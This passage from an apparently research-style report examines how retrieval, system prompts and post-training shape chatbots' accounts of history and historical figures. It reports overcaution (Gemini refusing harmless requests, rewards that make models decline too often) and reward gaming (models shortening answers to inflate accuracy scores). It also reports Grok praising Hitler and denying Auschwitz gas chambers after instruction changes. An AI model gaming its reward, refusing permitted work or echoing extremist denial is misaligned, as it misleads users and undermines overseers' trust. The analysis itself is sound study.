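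When the models answered each question using only English-language state media from the question's own country, two of the four, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, matched Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in its rivals', which put the gap above 100 per cent. Articles in a country's own language had a weaker effect. State media may argue their country's case harder in English because they are addressing foreigners, or English text may influence the models more. The team did not separate the two explanations.

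Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving a country's state media moves answers towards that country's claims. This conclusion follows from the gap when a territory has two claimants, because an answer that differs from Wikipedia's must name the other country. It does not follow when there are three or more, because the answer could favour any of the others. The gap is a ratio, so it does not show what percentage of answers changed.

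Pooling the claimants' outlets made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons, raised it in 2 and made no clear difference in 6. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, which is expected because Wikipedia was also the reference for judging the answers.

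This experiment concerned territories, not people, and the four models date from 2024. A question about which country a place belongs to can be answered in one word, whereas a biography involves many choices about what to include and how to describe it. The result makes it plausible that a search limited to one government's outlets would bias an answer about that government's founder, but nobody has measured the size of that effect.

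### People the model hardly knows

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) provides the best early evidence that retrieval helps. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. Without retrieved documents, models did poorly on unpopular subjects, and making the models larger barely helped. Retrieving a passage helped most with these subjects. For the most popular ones, large models often did as well or better without retrieval.

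Giving GPT-3 a retrieved passage corrected its answers to 17 per cent of the questions, but led to wrong answers on another 10 per cent that it had got right without the passage. Accuracy therefore rose only from about 34 to 41 per cent. In most of the new errors, the passage was irrelevant or misleading and did not contain the right answer. The researchers got better results by searching only when the subject was little-known.

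A simple formula shows why the same search engine can help with one person and harm with another:

accuracy with search = r × g + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a search finds a good page 85 per cent of the time, and the model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when it has one. For an obscure bishop, the model might be right 10 per cent of the time from memory and 5 per cent with a bad page, so searching would raise its accuracy to about 82 per cent. For Queen Victoria, it might be right 98 per cent of the time from memory and 60 per cent with a bad page, so searching would lower its accuracy to about 90 per cent. In practice, the loss would be smaller because a search would find a good page for Victoria more often than for the bishop.

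Models have learned far more facts since PopQA's 2023 results, as their rising scores on short factual questions show, so fewer historical figures now require a search. Current models may also be better at ignoring a bad page, but PopQA's results are too old to show this. The basic pattern in those results agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a relevant page helped most with rare facts.

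More recent research on current events shows how much a chatbot's accuracy can depend on whether a good page exists. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others tested models on false stories with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93 per cent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 per cent of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not account for the whole difference. For a provincial governor known only from one family's flattering history, retrieval may find no page that gives a different account.

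Older books could fill some of these gaps. Adak and colleagues collected autobiographies and biographies of 102 people and used a model to extend their Wikipedia articles. With ordinary retrieval, reviewers found that the new text merely summarised the existing article in 56 per cent of cases. The team then split the work into stages in which the model picked the relevant passage, extracted evidence, checked that the evidence was in the passage and wrote a summary. Reviewers judged 96 per cent of the resulting text informative and 92 per cent suitable for adding to the article.

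Adak and colleagues describe such books as a good source of correct information, but autobiographies are less reliable than that. The checking stage in their method confirms only that a statement is in the book, so false claims can pass. A general may name his school correctly in his memoirs but misrepresent who lost a battle. The method could therefore make a thin but neutral article more slanted.

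### Chatbots against search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine, so the two should be compared. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of both, run with NewsGuard in July. It used 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers turned each story into a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"), then put all 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

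The stories were very recent, so the chatbots probably relied more on their searches than on their training. The test is therefore informative about retrieval, but it is weak evidence about answers on historical figures, for which a model can draw on both its training and search results.

The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 per cent, and the rest were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Only in its sixth paragraph did Meta AI add that it could not find official confirmation.

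The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15 per cent. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link near the bottom was enough to pass. This favoured the search engines, because a user might never reach that link. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the average failure rate. With only 15 stories, the difference of 8 percentage points is fairly uncertain.

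The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the story. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

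The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them. The chatbots may have done better than the search engines because they can compare pages and comment on their reliability. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the numbers reported for the Taiwanese petition seemed to originate with Chinese state media. But sources still mattered, since Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones.

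Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published less favourable results the same month. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok neutral questions about claims they were checking, then asked again after publishing their own articles. They recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not publish the number of correct answers, so there is no error rate to compare with NPR's.

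Of the 33 listed errors that predate publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos, such as a fake image of a Ryanair window. The questions often linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image, and OpenAI said this affected the results. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people don't use them through the developer channel Full Fact used. A text question about a dead ruler is more like the remaining six errors. In one, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

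A new page can quickly change a chatbot's answer. In the second round of questions, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair image answered correctly after the fact check appeared. Grok also withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake Artemis II picture of Earth that Full Fact had already debunked. Some answers might have changed anyway, since chatbots vary between attempts, but several cited the new articles. A historian who publishes a correction about a minor bishop could similarly improve answers without waiting for a new model, if the search finds it.

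Web search did not always help in earlier tests. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits of ten chatbots, false answers rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. Refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same period, so answers that debunked the claim must have risen from 51 to 65 per cent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the changes to chatbots gaining web access and answering more questions. With search, they answered questions about stories they would once have declined to discuss, sometimes correctly and sometimes by repeating propaganda.

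### Encyclopedias written by AI

A chatbot may retrieve a page that was written by a chatbot. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and revised by the company's Grok models. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text. Musk presented Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compares the sources cited in 1,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were longer, at about 11,800 words against 10,200, but had 22 citations per 1,000 words against Wikipedia's 34. A model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. In articles on history and society, academic works made up 14 per cent of Grokipedia's citations and 36 per cent of Wikipedia's. In articles on culture, which include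 many biographies, the figures were under 5 per cent and 14 per cent. Across all subjects, the share of citations to user-generated content, such as personal blogs and forum comments, was almost five times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

The team also measured how much the two articles in each pair differed in their mix of source types. The measure, Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when the mixes are identical and about 0.83 when they have no type in common. The median for history and society was 0.31, but George Washington, Joan of Arc and Vladimir Lenin each scored 0.64, among the highest. A chatbot that answered from Grokipedia's article on Lenin would rely on very different kinds of evidence from one that used Wikipedia's.

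This does not show that Grokipedia's article on Lenin is less accurate. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified sources by type, not quality, and did not check whether the citations supported the text. They also chose articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised unusually often, which may have better sources than most. They cite more directly critical research, including one study that found more ideological bias in Grokipedia's biographies of politicians than in Wikipedia's.

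Chatbots cite Grokipedia much less often than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing software company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70. The count covers all subjects, so Grokipedia's share for historical figures could be higher or lower.

Even rare citations can mislead if a chatbot treats Grokipedia as independent confirmation. An early version of Grokipedia copied or adapted many Wikipedia articles, so an error about Joan of Arc could appear in both and look like agreement between two encyclopedias. Correcting the error in Grokipedia may also be difficult. Masnick and Moody, of the technology blog Techdirt, cite a finding by the publication Lawfare that Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026. Lawfare used SpaceX, another of Musk's companies,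 as a test case and found that its Grokipedia article still omitted its stock market launch weeks later.

### What depends on the choice of sources

Retrieval works well for correcting a false statement when reliable pages agree on the answer, such as a bishop's date of death. If no such page exists, an archive or university can publish one.

Slant is different because good sources can disagree. A developer who restricts searches to approved sites has to decide whether to include an official biography of a founder. Excluding it would lose facts along with the praise, as with filtering the training text. Labelling the source in the answer would at least tell readers who published a claim. The model could also report where sources conflict, but Li and colleagues' pooled searches suggest that supplying several governments' accounts does not by itself bring a model closer to an independent reference.

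Search companies already make such choices, mostly where users can't see them. Xu and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the websites cited in Google's summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page, but the top three results scored slightly higher than the cited sites. A reader checking an account of Mao cannot tell from the ordinary results which other pages the system considered.

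Correcting bias caused by visibility requires a different kind of search. A search for "inventor of radio" may bring up only pages about Marconi. The software could instead search for "rival claims to the invention of radio" in English, Russian and Italian, and keep at least one good page for each claimant. Somebody would still have to decide which languages to search and how strong a claim must be to be included, much as a developer must when reweighting the training text.

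## Cases in which a developer's instructions or post-training changed the history

A developer can change how a chatbot treats the past in every conversation by rewriting the system prompt or giving the model more post-training, whereas retrieval changes only the text a model receives for one question. Several such changes by developers have gone wrong in public since 2024, and the developers explained some of them in unusual detail.

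### Instructions and weights

A developer can undo a change to the system prompt within hours by deleting it. Post-training alters the model's weights, so the developer can reverse it only by returning to a saved copy or training again.

System prompts and post-training also differ in how easy it is to identify a cause. To test a system prompt, a developer can remove one line at a time, repeat the same questions and count the bad answers. This test, called an ablation, can mislead if two lines work together. Suppose a chatbot praises a dictator in 1 of 1,000 replies with neither line, 2 with the first line alone, 3 with the second alone and 40 with both. Removing either line almost solves the problem, so each looks like the only cause. The same two lines might have no effect on another model.

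An equivalent test of post-training is to train a copy of the model without the suspect examples. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies seldom release the examples.

### Gemini's pictures of the past

MobileSyrup (2024) reported that in February 2024, a new image feature in Google's Gemini drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers from the Nazi era. It also added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. Although these were images rather than written answers, they misrepresented historical people in ways that anyone could check in an encyclopedia.

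Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests that should clearly not show a range. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

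Google was trying to correct an earlier bias. According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report, the company said that image generators tended to favour lighter-skinned people without correction. Google's correction suited a picture of a modern football team but produced a false picture of an eighteenth-century congress.

Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on 22 February, the day before Raghavan's post, and promised extensive testing before turning the function back on. The Associated Press later reported that Google had fixed the product.

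Google and its critics agree that a deliberate effort to vary the people shown led to the false pictures, but they disagree about whether Google wanted the historical errors. Raghavan wrote that it did not. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Donald Trump, called the result "100% intentional" on a podcast and said that Google staff wrote rules that overrode the system. Raghavan did not explain in his post what "tuning" meant. It could mean post-training or instructions that software adds to a request before the image model receives it. Google published neither instructions nor training examples with the post, so outsiders could not check which it was.

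### Grok's praise of Hitler

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on Elon Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. The first change was public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The new instructions also told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users were already complaining of a rightward tilt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes.

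xAI blamed the second change. In the statement that Engadget quotes, the company explained that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added old, discarded instructions by mistake. They stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together they led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread when it should have refused.

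None of the three lines mentions Hitler or any other historical person, so a developer who reviewed them for historical bias would probably have approved them. A general instruction about tone can change how a chatbot describes a dictator, so a check of the system prompt has to cover the chatbot's answers as well as the prompt's wording.

xAI suspended Grok's replies, removed the old code and published the new system prompt. It did not drop the earlier idea entirely. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* lists revised instructions that still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok had substantial evidence for them. A later article from The Decoder places that permission in the prompt for Grok 4, the new model released that month, and reports that xAI had taken it out of the prompt for Grok 3.

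This is the best-documented cause among the cases here. The posts began within hours of the update, and xAI named the lines and says it tested them. But its statement does not include counts of bad replies with and without each line, and The Decoder notes that the company disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

According to Maginative, Musk posted on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" at the level of the foundation model, meaning the model underneath the instructions. The instructions could still have set off the replies, with the training text supplying the admiring language about Hitler. In that case, removing those instructions would stop the outburst without removing what the model had learned.

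In a second fault that month, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, although nothing in its system prompt told it to. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its maker and looked for the company's view. According to Willison (2025), xAI added a line on 15 July requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis, and made another change to stop the chatbot from giving its surname as Hitler. A historian could not have predicted either behaviour from the earlier published prompt.

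### The Turkish order and the French inquiry

On 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts, a Turkish court, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, blocked access to some of Grok's content. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025), the authorities accused the chatbot of insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic and died in 1938. Such insults are crimes in Turkey and carry sentences of up to four years. The order covered about 50 posts, according to the law scholar Yaman Akdeniz, cited in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Ankara's chief prosecutor also opened an investigation.

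The timing suggests that the faulty update of 7 July caused the posts, though timing alone can't establish that. The court order is also weak evidence of historical error, because Turkish judges were deciding whether the posts were insulting. A post can insult Atatürk without making a false claim about him, and a flattering legend about him wouldn't break the law against insults. Blocking the posts hid them from readers in Turkey but didn't change the model.

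In November 2025 Grok falsely wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus, a claim Holocaust deniers have long made. More than a million people died at the camp, most of them Jews. Newsday reports that the post spread widely, and The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* puts its views at a million. The latter also reports that the Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X and said it would analyse how the AI works.

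Investigators had opened that inquiry in January 2025 over alleged fraudulent data extraction. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, X denied the original allegations and called the inquiry politically motivated. X responded before the Auschwitz post appeared, so its response does not explain the post. In February 2026 the prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched the company's French offices.

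DW reports that Grok later generated a reply stating that the post was wrong. This shows that the model could also produce the correct account, but it doesn't explain the first answer or guarantee that later ones will be correct.

The cause of the Auschwitz post has not been established. Four months earlier, xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the Hitler posts, so they cannot be the direct cause unless they had been restored. A different instruction, denialist text in the training data, or posts in the same thread could explain it. The prosecutor's analysis might show which one did, since investigators can demand records that outside researchers cannot see.

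### DeepSeek and R1 1776

The developers of Gemini and Grok disowned some of the answers their chatbots gave, but DeepSeek's treatment of Chinese history looks more like a policy. Its chatbot refused to give a one-word verdict on Mao Zedong or Xi Jinping in the 2025 test described earlier, and it sometimes gives the government's position instead of an answer. When researchers at Perplexity, an American search company, asked DeepSeek's R1 model how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, it restated China's claim to Taiwan instead of making a forecast, according to eWeek. That question is about current politics, but a model trained to give an official line on Taiwan could plausibly do the same when asked about the leaders who shaped the dispute.

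Chinese law gives DeepSeek a motive to censor its chatbot's answers about history. The Associated Press reports that China's internet regulator audits AI models before release and requires them to filter out banned subjects, including the killing of pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The rule alone is not evidence of how DeepSeek complies.

At least part of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 was probably in the model's weights. DeepSeek had released those weights, so anyone could run the model without the company's website or its filters. In early 2025 Perplexity gave the weights further post-training to remove the censorship and released the result as R1 1776. This retraining would have been unnecessary if the censorship had existed only in DeepSeek's website software.

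Perplexity first had experts identify about 300 subjects that DeepSeek might have censored in R1. It then collected questions likely to draw a censored response and trained R1 to answer them openly. Perplexity did not change R1's pretraining, but it reports that the new model discusses the subjects the original avoided.

This shows that later training can reverse a refusal. It does not prove that later training caused the refusal, because post-training can also override a tendency that began in pretraining. The comparison of base models with their assistants is more direct evidence, though it concerns a different company. In that comparison, Alibaba's Qwen moved sharply towards China during post-training.

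According to the download page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model with more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects, in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. Perplexity also checked that the retraining had not damaged the model's mathematics and reasoning.

Those tests suit the aim of removing censorship, but they can't establish Perplexity's further claim that the model is "unbiased, accurate, and factual". An answer could inflate the death toll of the famine of 1959–61, or describe Mao as a villain in every sentence, without being evasive. Perplexity also chose the subjects for both training and testing. An independent check would need questions outside the 300 subjects, a reference account written by historians, and blind scoring of R1 against R1 1776. It should include rulers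 with no connection to China, because training a model to contradict one government's version of history may make it more combative about others.

### A chatbot sold as uncensored

Some companies advertise their chatbots as unrestricted. Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026), by Noa Schumann, describes an "alternative" chatbot that conservative influencers were using to spread disinformation about Europe. The outlet's Hungarian edition, which presents the story as a test of the chatbot, links the chatbot to Holocaust denial and racist conspiracy theories.

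An outside trial of this kind cannot identify the cause. The same denial could result if a company sold an existing model with new instructions, retrained one on selected examples, or chose one with weak safeguards. Only the new instructions would be quick to reverse.

The label "uncensored" also covers very different products, from Perplexity's model trained to discuss events that a government suppresses to a chatbot that denies the Holocaust, one of the best-documented events in modern history. A model that refuses less often is more informative only if the answers it gives instead are true, so a buyer would have to test refusal rate and accuracy separately.

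### From famous errors to an error rate

These cases show that a change made after pretraining can cause sudden and widespread errors. One mistaken update affected Grok's public replies for 16 hours, and Gemini's correction produced inaccurate images for anyone who asked for certain kinds of historical picture. Changes in pretraining text, by contrast, usually reach users only with a new model, which the developer has had months to test.

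These cases cannot show how common such errors are, because that also requires the total number of answers. The Turkish order covered about 50 posts, which would be 0.5 per cent of the total if Grok had written 10,000 relevant posts in that period, but 0.005 per cent if it had written a million. The million views of the Auschwitz post do not help either, since they measure how many times people saw one answer.

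The errors that attract public attention are also unusual. In the HistoricalMisinfo tests, models softened or left out facts far more often than they endorsed a distortion. Users share a picture of a Black Nazi soldier or a post praising Hitler, but few would notice that a biography of Leopold II covers the Congo in half a sentence. A developer who corrected only the errors that made the news would leave most of the bias in place.

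### Federal purchasing rules

The Gemini pictures helped to shape US government policy. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is a model that "changed the race or sex of historical figures" when users asked for pictures of people such as Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope. The order attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. It does not mention Google's explanation that the changes were an unintended side effect.

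The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, "prioritize historical accuracy" and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor would not comply, it can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

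The order works through the government's buying power, whereas Missouri's inquiry into the ranking of presidents relied on consumer protection law. The order's historical example fits its rules awkwardly because Gemini's errors were in pictures, while the rules cover models that generate language and leave the treatment of other models to later guidance.

That guidance came on 11 December 2025 from Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, required agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. For image generators they need only follow it where practicable. Every vendor of a language model must supply four things:

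- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, including details of post-training that affects factual accuracy, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for system prompts, especially those on how to answer when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. These records would help to explain a case like Gemini's or DeepSeek's, but Vought's memo does not require the vendor or the agency to publish them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

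Agencies have applied the principles unevenly. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter about including them in new orders. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, revised its contract clause several times. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to meet the principles, and the June draft required compliance. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

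The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the new wording, which asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and omits the word "historical". Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend a model at any time. The written duty is therefore milder, but officials have wide discretion over what counts as a fault.

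A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates that keep both original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells to both could face two standards for the same answer about a historical figure.

### Whether the rules favour one version of history

Critics argue that the rules themselves push companies towards the government's version of the past. The digital rights group EFF (2025) accepts that the government may buy services that reflect its own views. It objects to contracts that change what the public gets, because features built for a large customer often reach everyone else. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told the Associated Press that the order was "softer but still coercive" compared with China's direct regulation, and that companies would censor themselves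 to keep their contracts.

Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, disagreed. He pointed out that the order neither requires nor forbids any particular output. He reads it as letting a company even pursue an ideological agenda if it discloses how it guides the model. This fits the order's text, which lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

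The strongest evidence for the critics is the order's definition of DEI, which includes "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. Many historians use that concept to explain segregation in the United States. A vendor could keep it in an answer about Woodrow Wilson, who allowed federal departments to segregate their staff, and disclose the instructions behind the answer, but it would be easier to remove the concept and avoid the dispute. Vought's memo slightly weakens the pressure to remove it by omitting the phrase "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle.

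Lawfare objects that no vendor can guarantee historical accuracy in every reply, because language models have no mechanism for determining whether a statement is true and their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Vought's reliance on documents partly avoids this problem, but it also means that a company can meet the minimum requirements without anyone checking what its chatbot writes about the Founding Fathers.

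EFF, Secreto and Chilson were all making predictions, because they commented within weeks of the order, before agencies had any contract terms to enforce. Researchers could now test those predictions by asking models released before and after March 2026 the same questions about figures such as Wilson and Thomas Jefferson. They would also need to question models from companies with no federal contracts, because answers may have changed over that period for other reasons.

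## Trials of corrective post-training, and comparisons with the other remedies

Post-training probably contributed to Gemini's false pictures of the past, but developers can use the same methods to make a chatbot more accurate, without having to write the correct answers themselves. If a model writes ten accounts of somebody's life, some will contain fewer mistakes than others, and developers can train the model to make answers like the more accurate ones more often.

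### Training towards the more accurate biography

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tried this with 355 well-known people, such as Mary Wollstonecraft. They reserved 59 people for testing. For each of the other 296, a small Llama model wrote ten short biographies. Software scored each biography against Wikipedia using the method of Min and colleagues, then compared each person's biographies in all 45 possible pairs and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as better.

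The 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs without anyone having to check a claim by hand. Checking all 2,960 texts by hand would have cost almost $12,000 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.

The team trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lowers the following quantity for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(β × (a − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

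Here a is how much the log probability of the better biography has changed since training began, and b is the same change for the worse one. At the start both are zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better biography and halves that of the worse, a − b is ln 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss drops to 0.22. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

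A second version of the method needed no reference text. Software turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and had a model answer it 20 times. If 15 of the answers agreed, the claim scored 0.75. This would work for people without a Wikipedia article, but a myth that the model repeats every time would score 1.0.

The table gives the average number of correct and false claims in each biography of the people kept back for testing.

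| Model | Correct claims | False claims | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, trained on example answers | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia scoring | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama 1, confidence scoring | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 2, trained on example answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia scoring | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2, confidence scoring | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 |
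| Llama 2 Chat, as released | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Wikipedia scoring | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, confidence scoring | 20.9 | 4.8 | 81.2 |

The paper's headline result is that its best Llama 2 model had a 58 per cent lower error rate than Meta's own chat version, with 10.5 per cent of claims false compared with 25.2 per cent. But the more accurate model also made about two fewer correct claims per biography. When Tian and colleagues gave the chat version the same training, its error rate fell by a third, to 16.9 per cent, with no loss of correct claims. This is a fairer estimate of what a developer could have gained at the time.

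The team used the same kind of score for training and testing, so the model might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To find out, they paid people to check a set of Llama 1's biographies against Wikipedia. The checkers put accuracy at 58 per cent before the training and 85 per cent after it, while the automated score rose from 67 to 92. The automated score was about 8 points too high both times, but the model did become more accurate.

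The training also made sentences simpler and less conversational. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order, which can mislead, as with Henry VIII's remarriage. The models had only 7 billion weights and are long out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes about famous people, so the training would presumably improve them less.

### Accuracy at the cost of detail

The easiest way for a model to make fewer false claims is to write less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that in many earlier studies, training for accuracy alone tended to produce shorter, less detailed answers. According to the paper, including the number of claims in the reward does not fully solve this, because a model can still inflate its reward.

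*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for coverage as well as accuracy. In simplified form,

reward = α × recall + β × precision

where recall again measures coverage of a list of facts, and precision the share of true claims. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the list for Leopold II has 12 facts. A biography with ten claims, nine of them true, that covers six of the facts earns 0.25 + 0.45, or 0.70. One with four claims, all true, that covers three of the facts earns 0.125 + 0.50, or 0.625. If only precision counted, the shorter biography would win.

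The list consists of facts that the base model already states correctly. Software can prepare it before training starts, so there is no need to search the web for every answer, and the model gets no reward for guessing at facts it never learned. But the list leaves out any fact that the base model never mentions. If the base model never mentions the forced labour in the Congo, for example, the reward will not encourage the model to mention it.

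*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to let the user choose the balance between accuracy and detail. The training answers are each paired with a target level of accuracy, so that a user can put a percentage in the request. The test, again on biographies, records the number of facts as well as the share that are correct, so the results would show any loss of detail. A pupil checking dates might ask for high accuracy, while a historian looking for leads might accept more errors to get more names.

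Post-training can also reward a model for declining to answer, but the size of the reward is hard to set. *KARL* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model's reward depended only on whether an answer was right, its accuracy rose, but it stopped declining to answer altogether and made many false statements.

A reward for "I don't know" can make the model decline too often. Many training systems sample a group of answers to one question and rate each by how far its score is from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a question about a minor bishop draws six wrong answers, scored −1 each, and two replies of "I don't know", scored 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each "I don't know" gets a boost of about 1.7. The boost would be the same if "I don't know" scored −0.9, because the distance from the average and the standard deviation would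 shrink in proportion. Once all eight replies are "I don't know", the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it. *KARL* therefore proposes training in two stages, first exploring what the model can answer and then adjusting how often it declines.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included a set of mathematics problems, which a model can sometimes solve by reasoning for longer, but it cannot work out a bishop's date of birth that way.

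### Teaching facts the model never learned

A developer might prefer to teach the model the missing birthday by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects a model's other answers.

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions about people, places, authorship and other subjects. To find out which questions the model could already answer correctly, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took one answer at a temperature of zero and 16 at a temperature of 0.5. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as "highly known" if every answer at a temperature of zero was right. Of the facts tested, 36 per cent were unknown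 and 24 per cent were highly known.

The team then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as they learned them, they did worse on questions outside the training set. Accuracy on those questions closely followed

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

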